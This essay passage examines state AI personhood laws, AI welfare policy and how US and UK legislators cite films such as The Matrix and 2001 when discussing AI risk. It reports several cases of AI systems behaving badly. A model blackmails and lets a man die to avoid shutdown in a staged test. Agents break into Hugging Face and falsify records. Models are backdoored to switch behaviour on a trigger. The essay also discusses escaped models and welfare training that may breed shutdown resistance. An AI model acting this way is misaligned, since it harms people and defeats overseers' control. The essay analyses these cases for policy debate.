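In some states, bills denying personhood to AI were mainly about rights for nature. Voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights in November 2024, and three months later Representative Hunter Abell introduced a bill against what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda". It would deny personhood to AI, along with atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and the weather. The sponsor of Utah's law defended it by saying that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". Rost concludes that most of these states never debated AI consciousness as a separate question.

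None of the sponsors in these accounts mentions a film or a machine that rebels. Nichols came closest when she said she didn't want children "to be inferior to artificial intelligences", which is a fear about status. Claggett also wants to keep humans in control of machines, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*, but his bill would do this through courts and contracts. The film references came from SAN's reporter, who quoted *I, Robot*, and from Kalantry, who used the artificial humans of *Blade Runner* as her example of machines that might suffer. The sponsors may still have had the picture of a sentient machine in mind, but these accounts show only that their bills resemble it.

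### A closed question

Rost's main objection is that these laws settle an open question and include no provision for revisiting it. He doesn't think today's systems are conscious, and he accepts that none is a strong candidate under any leading theory. But he cites a survey of 582 AI researchers in which the median respondent saw a 25 to 30 per cent chance that some AI would have "inner experience" within a decade. He also cites the emotion-like representations that Anthropic found in one of its models, though these don't show that the model feels anything.

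Rost fears that such laws will discourage people from studying machine sentience. He compares them to a 1996 rule in which Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using its funds to promote gun control. The rule did not forbid research on gun violence, but funding for it fell by 96 per cent and stayed low for 24 years. The comparison is weak, as Rost partly admits, because the AI bills don't cover research budgets.

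Supporters can reply that they are worried about a more immediate danger. A company that has caused an accident has an incentive to argue that its software acted on its own, and critics accuse AI companies of using uncertainty about consciousness to avoid oversight. A legislature can also repeal a law, so none of these texts is permanent.

Rost's answer is that states can block the excuse and still come back to the science. Oklahoma could have had its law expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it. Another option is a trigger, so that a finding by a body such as the National Academies that the science had changed would force a review. He points to Britain, where a standing committee advises on animal sentience. (The British law does name the animals it covers, but ministers can add to the list.)

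Rost is more convincing about sentience than about personhood. Denying personhood to AI is a policy choice, and a state can defend it on practical grounds for as long as those grounds hold. The nonsentience clauses have no such defence, and the liability rules don't need them, so the simplest remedy would be to delete them. Kalantry notes that California has adopted a law that stops defendants who are sued over harm caused by an AI from arguing that it acted autonomously. This closes the loophole that Maynard and Claggett want closed, without requiring a court to decide whether a machine is sentient.

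### Very large harms

The European proposal would have been little help in a catastrophe, and could have made one more likely. A fund attached to each robot limits what its maker can lose, unless courts let victims claim more than the fund holds. Kalantry argues that developers with this protection would probably take more risks and release products they had not properly checked.

Denying personhood keeps the company liable, which at least gives it a reason to be careful. Ohio's bill could have applied to a case like the Hugging Face break-in if it had happened in Ohio and the bill had been law. OpenAI created and ran the agents, so it would have been their owner and responsible for the harm, whether or not anyone intended the break-in.

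A company can't pay more than it has, so a firm worth $50 billion that risks causing $500 billion of damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer can demand precautions before it agrees to cover the risk. The Oxford Martin School thought insurance might encourage safety work better than compensation does. But damages can't compensate people who have died, and even an insurer would struggle with a disaster that killed millions.

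Ohio's ban on AI controlling financial accounts would probably do little to stop a model that had escaped its developer and needed money to rent computers. The ban only settles who has a legal right to an account. An escaped model would probably use a stolen identity or a human accomplice, and a bank that believed its customer was human would have no reason to apply the rule.

The Ohio bill has no shutdown power like the one in the current kill-switch bills. Its provisions most relevant to a catastrophe are the safety evaluations and the duty to supervise risky systems. Evaluations "may be required", but the bill does not specify who can require them, and owners and developers have to report an incident only after serious harm. Neither duty depends on sentience, so a legislature could strengthen both without deciding whether machines can be sentient.

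### Cruelty and control

AI companies have to decide how to treat their models, whatever the models' legal status. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, to take effect on 12 November, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The ban covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, or research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, so the ban is a precaution and gives them no legal rights.

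Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", TechSpot reported in December. He argues that models will become very hard to control if developers tell them during training that their welfare matters.

This argument is about control. It would hold whether or not models can feel anything, so Suleyman could be right about it even if he is wrong about consciousness. A model that has learned to value its own welfare has one more reason to avoid being switched off or retrained, in addition to the instrumental reasons that come with almost any goal. None of the state sponsors makes this argument, although it links machine sentience to danger better than anything in their bills.

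The argument works better against some ways of training models than against Anthropic's rule. The rule covers how customers behave, and a company could enforce it without teaching its models anything about their own importance, although news of the rule will probably end up in training data. Anthropic's steering experiments are also some evidence against the argument. Strengthening the "calm" pattern made blackmail rarer, which gives even a developer with no interest in whether a model can suffer a reason to keep it calm.

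Researchers could test Suleyman's claim much as Tice and colleagues tested the effect of stories about AI. They could train two otherwise identical models, giving only one of them documents that say its welfare matters, and compare how often each allows itself to be shut down.

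## How films are cited in hearings and floor speeches

Members of Congress sometimes mention fiction, though the sponsors of the state personhood bills apparently did not. In a small set of records from the past ten years, members spoke of "science fiction" in general more often than they named a film, and those who named one soon moved on.

The table compares these records with the three pictures from fiction. The first column shows which part of the record each row covers. A dash means that nobody raised the picture in that part, with or without naming a film.

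| Record | Hidden AI | Off-switch | Resentful machine | Fiction cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce subcommittee, 30 November 2016 (reported remarks of two senators) | – | – | – | – |
| House of Lords AI committee, 2018 (passage on popular culture) | – | – | A humanoid robot, possibly murderous | Popular culture, as a foil |
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 16 May 2023 (opening statements and nine senators' questions) | Tests for models that copy themselves "into the wild" | A licence that an agency could take away | "a tool, not a creature" | "Science fiction", as an illustration |
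| The same subcommittee, 25 July 2023 (the chairman's opening line and one witness's proposals) | Systems that copy themselves | A kill switch | – | "Science fiction", as an illustration |
| House committee on China, 25 June 2025 (whole hearing) | – | A model that tried to avoid being turned off | A computer that could "turn on me" | *The Matrix*, as an illustration |
| Bernie Sanders, 8 December 2025 (whole speech) | – | – | HAL | *2001*, as an illustration |
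| Bernie Sanders, 25 February and 24 March 2026 (whole speeches) | – | – | – | "Science fiction", as an illustration |
| House Oversight roundtable, 16 April 2026 (press report) | – | – | – | *Star Trek*, as praise |

The words "Terminator", "Skynet", "kill switch", "sentient" and "escape" do not appear in the China committee's hearing, in any of Sanders's three speeches, or in the part of the May 2023 hearing that the table covers. Sanders used the phrase "science fiction" eight times across his speeches.

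We can't tell from these numbers how often legislators mention films. Even if 45 per cent of all such records mentioned Terminator, a random sample of five would include none that did about one time in twenty (0.55<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.05). These five are not a random sample either, since three are by the same senator and one was included because it mentions HAL. Nearly all the records are American, and the latest is from three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an event that may have changed how members talk. A word search also misses anything that members watch without naming, as when the China committee watched *The Matrix* and the stenographer wrote only "[Video shown.]"

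### The Lords and the murderous robot

The House of Lords committee's 2018 report is the only entry in the table that clearly uses fiction as a foil. The committee described AI in popular culture as "light-years away" from a more mundane reality. It thought a non-specialist could be forgiven for picturing AI as a humanoid robot, with or without murderous intentions, or as a clever voice without a body.

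That was a fair description of the technology in 2018. The committee told readers to forget the murderous robot, but the last of its five proposed principles for AI would forbid such a robot. The principle was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

"Deceive" is now the most relevant word in the principle. Since 2018, AI agents have falsified records and invented people to complete tasks, which could have sounded like something from a film at the time. The principle covers such conduct whether or not the machine looks human or intends to kill. A reader who remembered only the remark about popular culture could easily have dismissed deception as fiction, along with the robot.

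### Blumenthal and "science fiction"

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, opened the hearing of 16 May 2023 by playing a recording that sounded like him reading a statement on AI. He then revealed that software trained on his floor speeches had cloned his voice and that ChatGPT had written the words. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he said of such advances, "They are no longer fantasies of science fiction."

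Blumenthal was telling his listeners that something they knew from stories had become real. This looks like a foil because he contrasts the subject with fiction, but someone who uses a foil wants listeners to put the story aside. He used the phrase again on 25 July, saying that the future was "not science fiction or fantasy" but already here, according to *The Future is Here* (2023), a note on the hearing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Both times, the phrase makes the subject sound urgent without specifying which story has come true.

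The harms he listed in May were disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, fraud and voice cloning, and he called the loss of millions of jobs "perhaps the biggest nightmare". On that occasion, at least, he did not mean the story about machines taking over. The cloned voice was also a much better argument than the phrase, since anyone in the room could hear what the software did. He asked what would have happened if the voice had endorsed Vladimir Putin's leadership.

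Blumenthal's first questions to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, show how people at a hearing can lose sight of a danger even without the influence of films. Blumenthal quoted Altman's own statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, said he didn't think jobs were Altman's worst fear and pointed out that Altman had not said what was. Altman's reply was still vague. He said the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in many ways.

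The most lurid question got a more precise answer. Senator John Kennedy, who brought a kill-switch bill to the Senate floor three years later, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology, deliberately or not, to kill everyone, and to hurt them "the entire time that we are dying". He asked for two or three specific reforms. Altman proposed independent audits, an agency to license the most capable systems, and tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild".

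Kennedy's question sounds like a film plot, but the danger in it comes from people, and he asked what Congress should do about it. This gave the witnesses a reason to name points at which AI could be controlled. Marcus suggested a safety review before any wide release and an agency that could recall a product afterwards. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, had already got Altman to agree that an agency should be able to take away a company's licence. Recalling a product or taking away a licence can stop a system, though more slowly than the off-switch in a film.

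Altman drew a similar contrast when he told Blumenthal to think of GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, as "a tool, not a creature". This was good advice about GPT-4, but a system does not have to be a creature to do things its operators did not ask for. Altman himself proposed a test for self-replication, which would have made little sense for an ordinary tool.

In July, Stuart Russell, who wrote about the off-switch game, asked for a kill switch that would have to operate if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. The condition matters more than the switch because it defines when people should act. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into other computers, and the company took more than a week to notice.

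### The Matrix and the blackmail test

The only film clip in these records is from *The Matrix*. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, played it during his opening statement on 25 June 2025. He said it showed the last humans fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control" (committee transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). He called the army a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that at least matches human abilities and can act without human intervention.

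Krishnamoorthi used the clip as an illustration to introduce a bill he was already working on, the AGI Safety Act. But he blurred the danger of AI that nobody controls with the danger of AI controlled by a rival government. The machines in *The Matrix* are under no human's control, while his next sentence was about China trying to dominate AGI and about surveillance and suppression. Export controls on chips might slow a rival government, but they do nothing about an American system that its own developer can't control. He did address uncontrolled AI when he said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until it was known to be safe.

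He said the bill would require AGI to be "aligned with human values" and to comply with the laws that apply to humans. The drafters can't give orders to software, so they would have to decide who must make the AGI comply, as the European Parliament did with Asimov's laws.

The clip from *The Matrix* and Krishnamoorthi's comments on it fill only about a dozen of the transcript's 1,763 lines, and nobody mentioned the film again. In the same statement, Krishnamoorthi had shown a report that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, picked up on this and cited such bunkers as a reason to pay attention, evidently finding a real person's plans more useful than a film.

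Members returned to Anthropic's blackmail experiment, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had described. Krishnamoorthi got Clark to confirm that in another version the model had let a man die to save itself, though Clark stressed that this was an extreme test. Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, said he was troubled by the idea that his computer "could turn on me" and use his banking data, and asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies research such behaviour and publish the results.

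That was a weak answer, because publishing a result doesn't prevent the behaviour. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could act one way for six months and then another. Clark confirmed that developers can train a model to seem fine until a particular word or phrase triggers different behaviour, and estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to check a single model for this. Dunn said he was "not sure I feel a lot better".

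This was probably the hearing's most useful exchange on how a model could go wrong. Dunn began with something close to the resentful machine and ended with a real problem that people can address. The problem differs from the hidden AI in films because an office that installs such a model knows where it is. The office doesn't know how the model will behave later, so it needs to test the model before installing it.

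Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the House kill-switch bill a year later, was also there. He said that AI systems would soon do their own research and development, sometimes in ways "that we can't control", and asked where the red line was. Beall put it at the point where a system can build its own successors. Moran had presumably watched the clip too, but he attributed his worry to what he was learning about how AI works. His remarks are reasonable evidence that he was thinking about control long before the incidents he later cited, but not that a film led him to do so.

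### Sanders and HAL

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, brought up HAL in a floor speech on 8 December 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025). He was opposing President Trump's plan to stop states from regulating AI, and he organised the speech around seven questions. The first was who would be in charge of the change to "an AI world". The next five were about jobs, democracy, human relationships, the environment and war, and the last was whether AI threatened human control of the planet.

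Sanders mentioned HAL in a single sentence, saying that some people would remember the scene in *2001* in which the superintelligent computer "rebelled against its masters". He then cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did much of the early work behind modern AI and who had told him that it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than people. Sanders asked whether humans would then be giving up control of the planet, and added, "This, unfortunately, is not science fiction."

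The speech contains good evidence that Sanders used HAL as an illustration. He said that his staff had begun investigating AI several months before, and that he had held a public discussion with Hinton in November. The line was also prepared, since *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, an opinion article on his Senate office's website, uses almost the same words. A film he had remembered since 1968 could still have made him readier to believe Hinton.

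"Rebelled" makes HAL sound more resentful than it is. HAL is trying to avoid disconnection or to satisfy conflicting orders, much like the models in the shutdown and blackmail experiments. Sanders also left out the part of the story that would have been most useful to a legislature, which is that HAL can kill the crew because people gave it control of the ship. Greater intelligence might make a system harder to supervise, but somebody still decides whether to connect it to a power grid or a weapon, and a law can apply to that decision.

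Sanders was more careful in his question about war. He asked whether leaders would be more willing to fight if millions of robots replaced human soldiers, because they would no longer fear the public's reaction to soldiers' deaths. Robot armies are a familiar image from the *Terminator* films, but he did not mention the films, and the danger he described comes from politicians.

He did not mention HAL in his next two speeches on AI. On 25 February, he admitted that loss of control "may sound like science fiction" (Congressional Record, 2026). He relied instead on what researchers had told him, including that the people who build AI do not fully understand how it makes decisions. He said AI could already lie, cheat and "even blackmail". On 24 March, he said that people "used to make science fiction movies about" such things, and cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI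 wipes us out (Congressional Record, 2026).

The later speeches are better argued than the HAL passage, but they could mislead listeners in a way it did not. In March, Sanders concluded from the lying, cheating and blackmail that "we already are beginning to lose control of AI". The best-known blackmail happened in a staged test, so it is weak evidence that anyone was losing control of a model in use. A listener who knows that HAL is invented could still easily take the blackmail for a real crime.

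By then Sanders also had a remedy, a ban on new AI data centres, which he planned to introduce the next day. Unlike the HAL passage, the ban targets something lawmakers can control. Sanders had said in February that training the most advanced models would soon take an octillion calculations. That is 10<sup>27</sup>, ten times the reporting threshold in Biden's order, and the data centres that do it are hard to hide. A ban would probably slow the training of larger models in the United States. It would not stop a dangerous model already running in an existing data centre, or one in another country.

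### Crane's question

On 16 April 2026, two House Oversight subcommittees held a joint roundtable, which is less formal than a hearing. The House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026) gives the official subject as AI and American power. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, accepted that AI was here to stay. According to a news report on the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) page, he then asked whether anyone on the panel believed that in this race "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

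Crane's question sounds like a film trailer, but it doesn't fit any of the three pictures because he did not mention a machine that hides, resists or hates anyone. In his question, "we" cause the destruction by racing. A race could plausibly lead people to skip safety checks, so the cause is sensible, but he didn't say how the destruction would happen or at what point it could be stopped.

Robert Atkinson, who runs the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, said he didn't think AI was going to kill us, but that the government should "seriously fund AI safety research" because people needed to know much more about how the models work. His prepared points, ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026), began with productivity. If it grew one percentage point a year faster than expected, the economy would be 22 per cent larger by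 2045 than it otherwise would be. Crane's question therefore drew a safety recommendation from a witness whose main subject was growth, though Atkinson may have intended to make it anyway.

Another member, John McGuire, a Republican from Virginia, feared that an AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force because it had reached its own moral conclusion, which is almost the reverse of *The Terminator*. A machine that refuses an order is a little like HAL, but the report does not record him naming a film. The only reference to fiction it does record is a positive one from Eric Burlison of Missouri, who chaired one of the subcommittees. He called a company's automated factories "the closest thing to Star Trek I've ever seen", and later asked how districts could attract AI firms.

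### What members asked about instead

If film talk crowded out the more likely harms, one would expect members to spend their time on rebellious robots while witnesses tried to bring them back to biology, hacking or jobs. That isn't what happened at these three sessions:

| Session | What witnesses put first | What members mostly asked about |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Altman: licences and tests for powerful models. Marcus: persuasive lies on a huge scale. Christina Montgomery of IBM: rules for each use of AI | Jobs, elections, copyright, liability, a new agency |
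| 25 June 2025 | Clark: winning the race safely, then misuse in biology. Beall: the races for commercial dominance and superintelligence. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst: competition with China | Chips, electricity, jobs, state laws |
| 16 April 2026 | Atkinson: productivity | Government data, fake pornography, military uses, energy |

Members gave biology the least attention relative to what witnesses said about it. Clark warned the China committee that a system good at science is also good at the dangerous parts of science, and that the Chinese models his company had studied lacked the protections American firms add. Beall spoke of incurable viruses. None of the 14 members who asked questions asked about biological weapons. They spent more time on electricity. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat from New York, said China had added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, against just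 over 50 in the United States.

Hacking got slightly more attention. Zach Nunn, a Republican from Iowa, asked whether the United States was ready for an AI-accelerated cyberattack, but Mahnken answered mostly about China's faith in AI as a way to win a war over Taiwan. By the April roundtable, many members were worried about Anthropic's Mythos model and its apparent ability to break into banks and government agencies. A company's announcement, rather than a film, had prompted them to ask about hacking.

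In May 2023 the senators were very interested in deception, but nearly always in people using AI to deceive other people. Amy Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT for a message about a crowded polling station in Minnesota, and its reply directed voters to a made-up address. Josh Hawley worried about campaigns and foreign governments using models to predict and change opinion. A model deceiving its own operators is a different problem. Dunn came closest to raising it two years later, with his question about models that change their behaviour.

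Jobs came up at every hearing in the table. *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Sen. Ted Cruz, 2016) describes the Senate hearing of 30 November 2016 as the first in Congress to deal only with AI. At that hearing, Bill Nelson of Florida asked what to do if a whole occupation suddenly disappeared, Inverse reported. Nelson had tried to pass a computer crime law before *WarGames* came out, and in 2016 his example of an alarming future was Elon Musk's prediction that robots could take many people's jobs. Cruz warned that the United States could lose its lead to China and Russia, according to The Hill's *Overnight Tech*. Nine years later, the China committee was still discussing job losses and the U.S. lead in AI.

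These are reasonable subjects, and voters ask members about them. Akin Gump (2023), a law firm that summarised the whole May hearing for clients, listed the committee's concerns as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy, and economic and job security. Loss of control isn't on the list. Senators had spent almost no time on films, so its absence is better explained by their focus on problems their constituents already had.

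Loss of control got more attention in June 2025, when four of the 14 members asked about it. Krishnamoorthi and Dunn asked about Anthropic's experiments. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, began with Beall's testimony and asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, which could harm everyone even if American companies were careful. Moran asked about AI that does its own research. The clip may have made the subject easier to raise, but the witnesses gave members something specific to ask about. Similarly, in 1983 Dan Glickman's subcommittee watched *WarGames* and then learned about default passwords from a teenage hacker.

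### Skynet in the headlines

Some of the film references that people associate with Congress come from journalists. Futurism's *The Dawn of AI* (2016) said Congress was discussing "a World Run by Robots", but it opens with Cruz's much milder remark that AI was "already seeping into our daily lives". Nelson did talk about robots at that hearing, but as competitors for jobs.

In 2026, headlines about the kill-switch bills also used "Skynet" and "Terminator", although neither term appeared in the House sponsors' announcement or the senators' published remarks.

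Headlines can also exaggerate by using a member's own words. The report on the April roundtable put "fears of 'destruction'" in its title. "Destruction" was Crane's word, and he was the only one of the eight members whose remarks it describes who asked about human destruction. Journalists sometimes ignore a film that a politician mentions. Common Dreams left HAL out of the headline and opening of its article on Sanders's December speech. The article began, as Sanders had, with his question about who would control AI.

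Counting films in news coverage would give a poor estimate of how often lawmakers mention them. The count would probably include too many references to The Terminator, because an editor can add Skynet to a story about any AI bill and easily leave out a senator's single sentence on HAL.
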